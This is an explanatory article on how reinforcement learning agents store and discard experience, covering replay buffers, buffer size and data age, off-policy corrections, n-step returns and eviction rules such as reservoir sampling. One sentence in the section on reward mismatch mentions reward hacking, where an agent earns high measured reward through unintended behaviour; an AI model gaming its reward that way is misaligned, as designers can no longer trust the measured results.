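# Keeping and discarding stored experience and policies in reinforcement learning

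## What a reinforcement learning agent stores and how it forgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. Researchers use the method to train programs that play video games and control robots, and to improve language models. During training, the agent accumulates recordings of what it did and networks whose weights reflect those recordings. The people who run the training have to decide how much of this history to keep, and the right amount depends on what has changed since the agent recorded it.

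A two-legged robot learning to walk reads its joint angles, speed and tilt at each step, which together make up the state, s. Its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses actions, turns the state into an action, a, which is a set of motor torques that produces one stride. The body moves into a new state, s′. A reward function written by the designer gives a reward, r, such as one point for a good stride forward and nothing for a stumble. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely, and the loop repeats with a slightly different policy. Old data therefore comes from a policy at least slightly different from the one being trained, and this mismatch causes most of the problems with using that data.

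### What there is to keep

The smallest item worth storing is a transition, one recorded step (s, a, r, s′). A rollout is the whole sequence of transitions from one attempt at the task. Both usually go into a replay buffer, from which the algorithm draws its training batches. The replay capacity sets how many transitions the buffer holds, and the replay ratio sets how many updates the algorithm makes per new transition.

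The robot may also start with a pretraining dataset that it did not collect. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, names human demonstrators and conventional, non-learning controllers as possible sources. The robot also stores its network weights and saved copies of earlier policies, such as last week's slow gait, which never made it fall. If a language model plans the robot's errands, the robot can also keep written task records. A note that the loading ramp is slippery, for example, will change the robot's behaviour tomorrow without changing its weights.

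Training also leaves less obvious traces. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys them, mostly for supervised learning, where networks train on labelled examples. Optimizers, the routines that adjust the weights, store running averages of past gradients, and many training setups also keep an averaged copy of the weights. An average with decay rate β has a half-life of log 0.5 / log β updates, or about 7 updates at β = 0.9 and about 690 at β = 0.999. An engineer can reset these averages to zero, but the weights still depend on the path training took to reach them. For the same reason, emptying a replay buffer does not undo the effect its contents have already had on the network.

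### Where experience replay came from

The basic algorithms of around 1990 adjusted their networks once for each experience and then discarded it. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, called this wasteful, since some experiences are rare and others, such as those that damage the agent, should not have to be repeated. He instead used experience replay, which stores experiences and presents them to the learning algorithm again as if they had just happened. He tested it on a simulated creature that had to find food and avoid four enemies in a 25-by-25 grid. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits the idea to the 1992 article, though the abstract of Lin (1991), *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, already lists experience replay among its methods. Lin cautioned that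 the environment's laws must not change, or at least not rapidly, because otherwise past experiences may become irrelevant or harmful.

Experience replay became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced and applied to seven Atari games, using screen images as input. Mnih and colleagues trained for ten million frames, kept the most recent million in a buffer, and drew random batches of 32 transitions from it. They gave three reasons for the buffer: each transition can be used in many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between neighbouring steps, and the training data depends less on the current policy. Without a buffer, a robot that currently favours its left leg would train almost entirely on left-leg data and could get stuck favouring that leg. DQN beat all earlier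 methods on six of the seven games, but the paper has no comparison run without the buffer, so those scores do not show how much replay contributed.

### Deleting, overwriting and resetting

Forgetting can mean three different events. Of these, deleting data has the mildest short-term effect. If an eviction rule (which picks the stored item to remove when space runs out) deletes every recording of stairs, a robot climbs stairs just as well a minute later because its weights have not changed.

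Overwriting happens inside the network, where the same weights serve many inputs, so training on new data also changes the outputs for old inputs. The resulting abrupt loss of earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single digits. After a single round of training on adding two, the network could no longer answer the old problems properly. Deleting stored experience removes a protection against overwriting. While stair recordings remain in the buffer, training batches keep adjusting the weights towards climbing stairs. Once the recordings are gone, nothing counteracts the changes caused by training on flat floors.

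In a reset, the designer deliberately reinitialises some or all of the weights, typically because the policy has stopped improving, and the network relearns from the buffer. The network can't recover this way when a skill's weights have been overwritten after its recordings were deleted. If both the stair recordings and the stair-climbing weights are gone, the agent can regain the skill only from a saved earlier policy or through fresh practice on stairs.

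### Why an old transition can still be valid

Q-learning, the algorithm underneath DQN, estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For each transition the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

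where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state.

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the recording. They are determined by the reward function and physics, so they hold whichever policy chose the action. The old policy chose a, but the target only concerns what follows if the robot takes a, so it doesn't matter how likely the current policy is to choose it. The algorithm computes the last term from the current network and doesn't use the action the old policy took in s′.

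Suppose the robot once took a long stride, earned r = 1 and landed in s′, where its old policy chose another long stride. The current network assigns a value of 5 to a short step from s′ and 2 to another long stride. Q-learning uses the higher value, so with γ = 0.9 its target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the value of the action the robot actually took next, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, even though the current policy may no longer choose that action. Off-policy learning means training the current policy on experience from another policy, called the behaviour policy, which is often an older version of the same network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, classifies Q-learning as off-policy because its update does not depend on the next action taken.

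A robot cannot check every possible torque to find the one with the highest estimated value. SAC and TD3, two methods for continuous control, instead train a second network to propose the action at s′. The proposal comes from the current policy, so these methods, like DQN, can learn from experience that older policies collected. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists all three as able to replay past experience.

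Lin reports that Watkins had proved Q-learning finds an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, but the proof assumes a lookup table with one cell for each state and action. In a neural network, updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, and Lin argued that many consecutive updates on bad actions could lower the estimates for good ones. He therefore replayed only actions that the current policy would still choose with at least some minimum probability. In informal tuning of his Q-learner on one task, minimums of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 worked about equally well, and only a minimum of zero, which filters out nothing, did badly. Mnih and colleagues later sampled their buffer uniformly without such a filter and saw no divergence, so the filter is not always necessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that with neural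 networks, learning from very old transitions "is not guaranteed to be harmless".

A separate weakness is that the maximum includes actions that may never have been tried in s′. The network's value estimates for those actions are guesses, and the maximum favours overestimates. The harm depends on coverage, the degree to which the stored data include the states and actions that the learned policy would visit. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), an algorithm with no protection against overestimation typically needs data that cover every policy it could learn. With weaker coverage, the best available guarantee is that the learned policy will do at least as well as any policy that the data cover well.

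### Why policy gradients need fresh data or a correction

The other large family of methods skips the maximum and adjusts the policy directly. A policy gradient is an average, over the states and actions that the current policy produces, of

A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would increase that probability, and the advantage A(s, a) measures how much better a is than the policy's usual behaviour in s. The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's behaviour, so computing it requires samples from that policy, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* states. Rollouts from an earlier policy reflect that policy's action probabilities instead, and *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) describes the result as a bias that compounds from update to update. On-policy methods therefore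 usually discard each batch soon after use.

The standard correction is the importance ratio:

π_current(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

If the old policy took the long stride half the time and the current one takes it one time in ten, the ratio of new to old probability is 0.2, and the recording counts for a fifth of its former weight. Large ratios are more dangerous because one noisy recording can dominate a batch. For example, an action whose probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5 counts tenfold. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, uses the ratio to get several updates out of each batch and clips it to limit how far the policy moves. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that PPO clips the ratio because the variance of the corrected estimate grows without bound as the two policies drift apart.

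Correcting a whole rollout means multiplying the ratios of its steps. Fifty steps at 1.1 each give about 117, and fifty at 0.9 give about 0.005. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes the same point about language models, where every token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, and notes that practical systems typically use one ratio per token instead. This avoids the extreme products, but a per-step ratio corrects only how often the policy picks an action in a given state, not how often it reaches that state. If the old gait stumbled constantly, its recordings are full of near-falls that today's robot hardly ever meets, and per-step ratios leave them overrepresented. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this remaining bias and adds that practitioners still widely use the simple ratio because it is easy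 to compute.

### Three faults that look alike

Old data can cause problems in three ways. Policy staleness is the gap between the behaviour policy and the current policy. Environment mismatch means that actions no longer have the consequences recorded in the stored transitions. Reward mismatch means that the stored rewards differ from those the current or intended reward function would give. All three can produce the same symptom, such as a robot that walks badly after training on its buffer.

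The stored long stride shows the difference between them. Suppose the designer, worried about the motors, starts deducting 3 points for high torque. Or suppose a knee motor weakens, so the same torques now cause a stumble that earns 0 and leads to a state whose best action is worth 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the network's values for the next states stay fixed here, though a new reward function would change them too.

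| What has changed since the recording | Correct target now | Target from the stored transition |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy | 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The reward function | −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 | 5.5 |
| The knee motor | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 5.5 |

The importance ratio doesn't correct for the changes in the last two rows. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, p(s′|s, a). The ratio is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the environment hasn't changed, the transition probabilities cancel, leaving only the policies' action probabilities. After the knee weakens, an unknown factor p_new/p_old remains at every step. The ratio also doesn't include rewards, so it can't correct for a change in them.

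The remedies differ. Q-learning can mostly use stale data as it is, while a policy gradient must reweight or discard it. For reward mismatch, the engineer can often keep the transition and correct only the reward. The recorded action contains the torques, so a short script can replace 1 with −2. The same fix works for reward hacking, where the agent earns high measured reward by behaviour the designer did not intend, provided that the record holds whatever the corrected reward depends on. Environment mismatch is harder to fix, since a script cannot work out where the stride would have ended with a weak knee without an accurate model of the damaged robot. If there is no such model, the robot has to collect new data, and the designer has to decide what to do with the old recordings meanwhile. Deleting them is not always right. In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based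 Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) found in simulated walkers with weakened motors that restricting training to recent data helped when the change was permanent and hurt when the old dynamics kept returning.

### Exploring, preserving, and who decides

There is a reason to discard some of an agent's past even when every stored transition is valid. Suppose the robot has discovered a safe shuffle. If it keeps shuffling, it stays upright and earns steady reward, but it records mostly shuffling and may never gather the data it needs to learn a proper stride. If the designer wipes its weights, it will try many different movements and fall often, and falls cost money on a physical machine. Lin saw the same tension between acting for information and acting for reward. His agents chose actions partly at random, and became more random when they were stuck in a small area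 without food.

Off-policy learning eases the conflict, because the behaviour policy can experiment while the algorithm learns about the best gait from the results, though the robot still walks less well when it takes random strides. DQN chose every action at random at first, cut the share to one in ten over the first million frames, and held it there. Deleting data does not by itself make a robot explore. A robot that shuffles will keep shuffling after someone empties its buffer, and will refill the buffer with less varied data than before. To change what the robot tries, the designer has to change the policy or the way it picks actions.

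Before training begins, the designer usually decides what the agent will store and how it will forget. Lin's agents replayed experience from their 100 most recent plays and were more likely to replay the newest. DQN always overwrites old transitions with recent ones, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that the buffer does not distinguish important transitions from the rest. *Experience Replay Optimization* (2019) comes fairly close to letting the agent choose for itself. It uses a second policy that learns which stored transitions to train on to improve the agent's performance, but it leaves open which to delete.

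## Choosing how much experience to keep and for how long

DQN's buffer of a million transitions became a convention. *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (Zhang and Sutton, 2017) found the same size in work on Atari games, simulated bodies and a physical robot arm, and remarked that nobody bothered to tune it. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026) reports that it is still the default in widely used implementations of SAC and other off-policy methods. A million can be far too many for one agent and too few for another, depending on how much the policy changes while the transitions sit in the buffer and how the algorithm turns them into training targets.

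### Capacity, age and replay ratio

Changing the size of a buffer usually changes two things at once, and Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, set out to separate them. One is the replay capacity and the other is the age of the data. A transition's age is the number of gradient updates the learner has made since the agent recorded it, and the age of the oldest policy in the buffer is the age of its oldest transition. The replay ratio links the two. Once a buffer that always drops its oldest item is full,

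age of oldest policy = replay capacity × replay ratio

DQN makes one update for every four steps. With a buffer capacity of one million transitions, each transition stays for a million further steps, so the oldest data are 250,000 updates old. Age is only a rough proxy for policy staleness, since if the policy cycles through a few behaviours, old data can still match what the agent does now.

Suppose an engineer enlarges this buffer to ten million transitions. If the ratio of updates to steps stays at 0.25, the agent still takes four steps per update, but the oldest data become 2.5 million updates old. To hold the age at 250,000 updates, the engineer has to cut the ratio to 0.025, or 40 steps per update. A million updates then take 40 million steps rather than 4 million. For a robot that takes 50 steps a second, that is more than nine days of continuous walking instead of 22 hours.

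A larger buffer spreads the uses of each transition over a longer time but does not change how many there are. At a ratio of 0.25 updates per new transition, with batches of 32, the algorithm draws eight stored transitions for each new one. Under uniform sampling, it therefore uses each transition about eight times before discarding it, whether the buffer holds a thousand transitions or ten million. Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, call the product of ratio and batch size, here eight, the replay volume.

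### What a tenfold buffer did for Rainbow

Fedus and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Rainbow, a successor to DQN. Their version adds four components to DQN: n-step returns (explained below), prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large prediction errors more often, the Adam optimizer, and C51, which predicts a distribution of future rewards instead of a single average. They trained it on 14 Atari games, with three runs per game, at five buffer capacities and four ages of the oldest policy. They left out two combinations, which needed about 126 and 400 steps per update, because these would have taken too much computation. All agents made the same number of updates with the same batch size. The table gives the median change in score relative to Rainbow's standard setting of one million transitions and an oldest policy of 250,000 updates.

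| Capacity (transitions) | Oldest policy 25,000 updates old | 250,000 | 2,500,000 | 25,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −31.9% | −70.0% | −78.1% | −74.9% |
| 316,228 | +12.4% | −57.4% | −73.9% | −76.6% |
| 1,000,000 | +16.9% | 0 | −56.8% | −77.4% |
| 3,162,278 | not run | +13.0% | −16.7% | −72.1% |
| 10,000,000 | not run | +18.3% | +28.7% | −54.6% |

More capacity at the same age generally helped, and so did younger data at the same capacity. Changing the buffer size without changing the replay ratio also changes the age of the data, and results then went from −31.9% at 100,000 transitions to +28.7% at ten million. Making the buffer ten times larger while holding the age at 250,000 gave +18.3%.

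The benefit of younger data is hard to separate from the benefit of more play, because every agent made the same number of updates and, at a given buffer capacity, those with younger data took more game steps. The million-transition buffer with an oldest policy of 25,000 updates gained 16.9%, but its agent took ten times as many game steps as standard Rainbow. Comparing agents with the same ratio of updates to game steps removes this difference. At a ratio of 0.025, a tenfold increase in both capacity and age moved the gain only from 16.9% to 18.3%, and at about 0.079 the gain moved from 12.4% to 13.0%. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. At a ratio of 2.5, Rainbow lost more than half its score at every capacity tested. Much of the variation in the table therefore follows the amount of new experience per update. Buffer size made the clearest difference at the standard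 ratio of 0.25.

### Why sparse-reward games did better with older data

The ten-million row is an exception to the trend. In that row, the agent with the older data gained more, 28.7% against 18.3%, although the other agent had played ten times as many steps. Fedus and colleagues attribute this to Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games in which the player must make many correct moves before receiving any reward. Younger data improved the scores on most games but sharply reduced them on these two.

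Both buffers held the latest ten million steps, but the policy was updated 2.5 million times while generating one buffer's steps and only 250,000 times while generating the other's, so behaviour in the second probably varied less. When reward is this rare, a lucky episode under an earlier policy may be the agent's only example of success, and agents that trained only on the newest policies' data did not seem to find the reward. Another possible reason is that, at a ratio of 0.025 and a batch size of 32, uniform sampling uses each transition only 0.8 times on average, so the network could easily never be trained on a rare success. Rainbow's prioritised sampling makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out.

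The reversal in the overall medians is weaker evidence than the drop in the two games. When Fedus and colleagues resampled their runs, the two medians averaged 24.7% and 17.6%, with standard deviations of 6.5 and 2.9 points, so the gap is about as large as the noise.

### The part played by n-step returns

The larger buffer barely changed the original DQN's score, which rose by 0.1% with the ratio fixed and fell by 0.4% with the age fixed. To find out which of Rainbow's components let it benefit from a larger buffer, Fedus and colleagues added each one to DQN separately and removed each one from Rainbow. They then measured how a tenfold increase in buffer size affected each variant's score on 20 games, with the ratio fixed.

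| Component | Gain from tenfold buffer when added to DQN | Gain from tenfold buffer when removed from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| n-step returns | +24.8% | −2.3% |
| Prioritised replay | +1.5% | +17.3% |
| Adam | −0.6% | +27.0% |
| C51 | −3.0% | +26.6% |

Only n-step returns mattered in both directions. The ordinary one-step target contains a single recorded reward, whereas an n-step return adds up n of them before the network's estimate:

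r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a)

With n = 3, the value these experiments used, one update carries a reward back three steps, and the network's own errors count for less. But every reward after the first depends on actions the old policy chose. For example, the robot's long stride earned 1 and led to a state that the current network values at 5, which gives a one-step target of 5.5. Suppose the robot, still following the old policy, then stumbled twice for no reward and reached another state worth 5. The three-step target is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.6. The stride's target is lower because of stumbles that the current policy would not make. Panahi and colleagues call this a pessimistic bias. Importance ratios could correct it, but researchers generally avoid them here because their variance is high.

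N-step returns are the component most exposed to stale data, so it is surprising that they are what makes a larger buffer useful. Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that n-step returns multiply the network's estimate by γⁿ, which is smaller than γ, so errors in the estimates compound less. But when they gave one-step DQN the same smaller factor, a larger buffer still did not help. The second was that n-step returns are noisier, because they sum several random outcomes, and that a larger and more varied buffer offsets the noise. To test this, they switched off sticky actions, a setting that randomly repeats the player's previous move. The gains from a larger buffer shrank, especially for larger n, but did not disappear. Noise therefore explains part of the effect, and the rest remained unexplained.

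They also trained agents entirely on the recorded history of another DQN agent, 200 million frames per game. Values of n above 1 still improved the scores. On Atari, at least, short n-step returns help even when the data is very stale.

### When a large buffer does harm

Zhang and Sutton had reached a more pessimistic conclusion three years earlier. They ran Q-learning on a grid maze, on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and on the Atari game Pong. Their buffers held 100 transitions or more, and the agent made one update on ten transitions at every step. With a lookup table in the maze, the agent learned fastest and finished best with a buffer of 100. With a neural network in the same maze, it learned nothing with that buffer, apparently because the network overfitted to the latest transitions. It learned quickly with a buffer of 10,000, but never found the best route with 100,000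 or a million. On Lunar Lander, a buffer of 1,000 worked best, and the agent failed to solve the task with either of the two largest buffers.

They blame delay. If the algorithm draws one transition per step from a full buffer of size m, the probability that it draws a particular new transition within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

In 100 uniform draws with replacement, the chance of sampling a new transition at least once is 63% from a buffer of 100 transitions and about 0.01% from a buffer of a million. If the new transition comes from a robot's first successful stride, the robot will probably spend a long time shuffling before that stride affects its policy.

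Zhang and Sutton's remedy, which they call a workaround, is combined experience replay, which adds the newest transition to every batch. In their experiments, the other nine transitions in each batch came from the buffer. In the maze with a lookup table, agents with very different buffer sizes then learned at similar speeds. With neural networks, the change sped up learning in the maze and improved the large-buffer agents on Lunar Lander, but it did little on Pong.

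Fedus and colleagues note that their DQN result differs from this one, since making the buffer ten times larger left DQN's score unchanged. But the two experiments covered very different ranges. Zhang and Sutton's runs lasted fewer than a million steps, so their largest buffer kept everything back to the agent's first random moves. On Atari, even ten million transitions were a small part of the run, and the agent discarded its earliest play long before training ended. Buffer size should probably be judged relative to the length of training and how fast the policy improves, though neither paper tests this directly.

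### Rules that change the size during training

A fixed capacity also doesn't adjust to the pace of policy change, which is usually fast at first and slow later. Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the learning dynamics of a one-dimensional toy game and found that, with batches of ten, learning was fastest at a capacity of about 250 and slower with smaller or larger buffers. With batches of 40, larger buffers were better. Since the best size is hard to know in advance, they proposed letting the buffer grow and shrink.

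Their rule uses the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the network's current estimate and its target for a transition. At regular intervals (every 20 steps in their benchmark experiments), the algorithm adds up the absolute errors on the oldest part of the buffer. If the total has risen since the last check, the network may be overfitting to recent data, so the algorithm adds 20 places to the buffer. If the total has fallen, the algorithm deletes the 20 oldest transitions and shrinks the buffer.

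On CartPole, a pole-balancing task where keeping everything worked best, the rule correctly enlarged a buffer that started at 100. On MountainCar, where the best fixed size was about 50,000, it enlarged a buffer of 20,000 and reduced one of 150,000, beating the average result of the corresponding fixed buffer in 62% of trials for the first and 86% for the second. On Acrobot, which favours smaller buffers, it did so in 100% of trials from one starting size and 95% from another. Liu and Zou warn that the rule tends to shrink the buffer, because ordinary training reduces the error on all data. They suggest requiring the error to fall by some margin before deleting anything. Another problem is that if the robot's knee weakens, errors on old strides may rise because those recordings are now wrong, and the rule will then keep them longer.

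Tan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *RLx2*, measure the policy instead. They were training very sparse networks, with most connections removed, whose value estimates are less reliable. Their algorithm takes the K oldest transitions in the buffer and computes

D = (1/K) Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖

where aᵢ is the recorded action and π(sᵢ) is what the current policy would do in the same state. If D exceeds a threshold, the algorithm removes the oldest transitions until D falls below it again. While the robot's gait is changing fast, the buffer stays short, and as the gait settles, the buffer can grow.

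Experiments on simulated walking tasks compared this rule with fixed and unlimited buffers. Agents with small fixed buffers learned faster at first but could end with lower performance, and agents with an unlimited buffer could do poorly throughout. Agents with the adjustable buffer did best, and their results depended little on the exact threshold.

Tan and colleagues also address stale experience in n-step returns. They split the expected error of an n-step target into two parts, one from the old policy's actions and one from the network's own inaccuracy, which is multiplied by γⁿ. They use one-step targets early in training, when old actions are most misleading, and later switch permanently to longer ones. Averaged over four tasks, the final score relative to a full-sized network was 88.1% with one step, 99.7% with three, and 94.6% with five. The best length varied by task, and on the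 Ant task one step did as well as three.

### Do the findings hold for current algorithms?

Many robot-learning systems now collect data from thousands of simulations at once, which can fill a buffer within far fewer updates. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a version of SAC on 1,024 parallel simulations and makes two updates for every 1,024 new transitions. At that ratio, a buffer of ten million transitions covers only about the last 19,500 updates, compared with 250,000 for DQN's buffer of one million. A buffer of one million would hold fewer than a thousand steps from each simulation.

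They varied the buffer size on two tasks with robot hands and two with a walking humanoid. Performance improved as the buffer grew to ten million transitions. A buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the algorithm drew recent, better data less often, though final performance could be slightly higher given enough time. Their main runs in these simulators lasted 50 million steps, so a buffer of that size would keep all the data.

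FlashSAC gained from larger buffers while using one-step targets; Kim and colleagues used three-step returns only for tasks with camera images. The finding that n-step returns are necessary to benefit from a larger buffer therefore does not hold for every off-policy method. FlashSAC differs from DQN in too many ways, including network size, normalisation and exploration, to tell what allows it to benefit without n-step returns.

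FastTD3, a fast off-policy method for parallel simulators, is another example of an algorithm that depends on a large store. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that FastTD3 lost a large part of its performance with a smaller buffer, while the paper's own on-policy method barely changed. On-policy methods can still use older data for part of their training. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method that trains its value network, but not its policy, on a buffer. Across three small games with hidden information, raising the buffer's capacity from 1 to 64 times the size of the newest batch of play did not make the agents worse. Age limits for language-model rollouts are a separate problem because the stale data there usually trains the policy itself.

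Korniak and colleagues also found that a large buffer can hurt, as earlier work had. They trained a single multi-task agent on simulated humanoid tasks, and with uniform sampling, a buffer of about 300,000 transitions beat one of a million. But a million-transition buffer did better than both when the probability of drawing a transition rose exponentially from the oldest to the newest. The data drawn this way was as recent on average as the small buffer's, and the older transitions remained available. In this case, the damage came from drawing old transitions too often, not from storing them.

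Favouring recent data helped more as replay volume fell. Korniak and colleagues varied the replay ratio from 2 down to 1/16 and the batch size from 256 down to 16. At high volumes, favouring recent data performed about the same as uniform sampling, because uniform sampling already used plenty of recent transitions.

Capacity also matters less if each stored item covers more time. Panahi and colleagues keep a small buffer of recent transitions and compress older ones by joining n consecutive steps into one long transition, which stores the first state and action, the summed reward, and the state and action n steps later. Each long transition starts where the previous one ended. This chaining matters because the target for a transition depends on the value of the state it leads to. If the algorithm keeps only scattered single transitions, it may never train on that next state and correct its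 value. In a test that compressed 1,000 transitions from Pinball, a ball-steering task, to about 100, the chained version learned accurate values, while the scattered version diverged.

Old n-step rewards tend to underestimate the current policy's returns, so the training loss gives more weight to targets above the current estimate than to targets below it. The method matched a standard large buffer in Pinball and on 12 Atari games while using 10 to 50 times less storage. For these tasks, the period a buffer covers seems to matter more than the number of transitions it holds.

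### Measurements that reveal a bad choice

Before training starts, practitioners can calculate the age of the oldest data used in updates, the average number of times each transition will be used, and the fraction of the whole run that the buffer will cover. With parallel simulations, it also helps to divide the buffer's capacity by the number of simulations, because a buffer that holds only part of an episode from each simulation may never contain the beginning and end of a task at the same time.

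A buffer that is too small lets the network forget situations that the agent no longer visits often. One way to check is to save a small sample of transitions as they leave the buffer, never train on it, and track its TD error. If its error rises while the error on the current buffer falls, the network is fitting recent data at the expense of older data. This is close to Liu and Zou's signal and is ambiguous in the same way if the environment or reward has changed. It is safer to test the skill directly by putting the robot back on the stairs and seeing whether it can still climb them.

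Tan and colleagues' policy distance is the most direct way to check whether a buffer is too old. Recorded actions usually include random exploration, so even fresh data will have some distance, and it is more useful to compare the oldest and newest transitions in the buffer. Data with a low distance are not necessarily safe to use, because the motors or the reward function can change while the policy stays the same. With n-step returns, the engineer can also compare the n-step and one-step targets on old transitions. If the n-step targets are consistently lower, and the gap is much smaller on new transitions, the old policy's mistakes are probably pulling the estimates down.

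Combined experience replay, which adds the newest transition to each batch, can also serve as an easy test. Zhang and Sutton did not expect it to help when the buffer was already the right size, so a clear improvement suggests that new data are taking too long to have an effect. Favouring recent transitions in general tests the same thing, and if it helps, the engineer may not need to delete anything.

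The most reliable way to check a buffer size is to train with buffers about three times smaller and three times larger, at the same replay ratio, and to let the runs finish, because short runs favour small buffers. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the small buffers led early but could fall behind later. Kim and colleagues found that the largest buffer started slowly but could end slightly ahead.

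## Choosing which experiences to keep when storage is full

Suppose the robot trains on stairs for a week and then moves to flat floors. If its buffer holds 10,000 transitions and always drops the oldest, the last stair transition is gone after 10,000 steps on the flat, or 200 seconds at 50 steps a second. A buffer ten times larger delays this by only half an hour. The designer can also keep the buffer the same size and change the eviction rule, but any such rule relies on a guess about which transitions the agent will need later.

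| What leaves first | Assumption about the future | Sign that the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest transition | It will resemble the recent past | An old skill collapses soon after its last recording leaves |
| A random transition (reservoir sampling) | Situations will matter in proportion to how often they have occurred | New tasks take longer to learn the later they arrive |
| The least surprising transition | The worst-predicted transitions have the most left to teach | Old skills fade although the buffer is full of their hardest moments |
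| The transition with the weakest reward | A few strong outcomes hold most of the useful information | The agent values the goal correctly but not the steps leading to it |
| The transition with the most close neighbours (coverage) | Any state may matter, however rare | Performance in the most common situations becomes unsteady |

### Reservoir sampling step by step

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of everything the agent has recorded so far, and it works without knowing how long the run will last. For a buffer with M places:

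1. Store the first M transitions.
2. When transition number t arrives (t > M), draw a whole number j at random from 1 to t.
3. If j is M or less, put the new transition in place j and delete the one that was there. Otherwise discard the new transition.

The new transition enters with probability M/t. Each stored transition has a 1 in t chance of being the one that leaves. If every earlier transition was in the buffer with probability M/(t − 1), its probability after this step is

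M/(t − 1) × (1 − 1/t) = M/t

which is the same as for the newcomer.

After 100,000 transitions, each one has a 10% chance of being in a reservoir buffer with 10,000 places. Transition 50,000, for example, had a 20% chance of being stored and then a 50% chance of remaining until now. The buffer holds about 1,000 of the newest 10,000 transitions, give or take a few dozen, and about 9,000 earlier ones. An oldest-first buffer of the same size would hold only the newest 10,000. After a million transitions, the reservoir holds only about 100 of the newest 10,000 and discards about 99 of every 100 new arrivals without storing them.

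So the reservoir keeps experiences of the stairs but leaves less room for whatever the robot is learning now. It also doesn't remove outdated experiences, so if the environment has changed, much of what it keeps may be wrong.

### Comparing the rules on sequences of tasks

Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, tested four of these rules against the oldest-first buffer. Their method scores every transition and removes the lowest-scoring one when space runs out. Giving each transition a single random score when it arrives produces reservoir sampling. The surprise rule uses the size of the TD error as the score. The reward rule uses the absolute value of the discounted return that followed, so a heavily penalized crash also ranks highly. The coverage rule counts how many stored transitions lie within a fixed distance of each one and removes from the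 most crowded region.

In all four cases, the selected transitions formed a long-term memory alongside a small buffer that discarded its oldest transitions first, and the network trained on both. When Isele and Cosgun trained the network on the long-term memory alone, it performed acceptably but less well, because a sample of the agent's whole lifetime contains few recent transitions.

The main test was a simulated car deciding when to cross five kinds of road intersection. The network trained on 10,000 experiences from each intersection in turn. With an unlimited buffer, it kept its earlier skills and did better than separate networks with the same amount of training per task. With a buffer that held 1,000 experiences and discarded the oldest first, it lost earlier skills. For instance, training on a six-lane crossing lowered its success on all the single-lane tasks.

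Reservoir sampling and selecting for coverage prevented forgetting, while selecting by surprise or by reward did not. Both successful methods performed nearly as well as the unlimited buffer, with reservoir sampling slightly better and somewhat steadier than coverage. This comparison used only three runs on one order of tasks, which Isele and Cosgun chose because it produced forgetting. Reservoir sampling also performed best in a grid world with four rooms and in a digit-recognition test where the network was trained on only two digits at a time.

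Isele and Cosgun argue that selecting by surprise fails because a large TD error marks something the network has not learned, while the memory is meant to preserve what the network has already learned. Keeping the transitions with the smallest errors did not work well in exploratory tests either. Selecting by reward leaves out the uneventful steps that lead up to the reward. If a robot stores only the moment it reaches the top of the stairs, it has no data from which to learn the value of the first step.

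Surprise-based storage did relatively well on digit recognition, possibly because a misread digit comes with its correct label, so a large error reliably marks a hard example. A large TD error can also come from a random reward or from the network's own bad estimate of the next state. *SuRe* (2025) applies surprise-based storage to language models that train on one task after another, a setting closer to digit recognition than to the car task. It scores each text by how low a probability the model assigns it.

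### When a brief experience matters most

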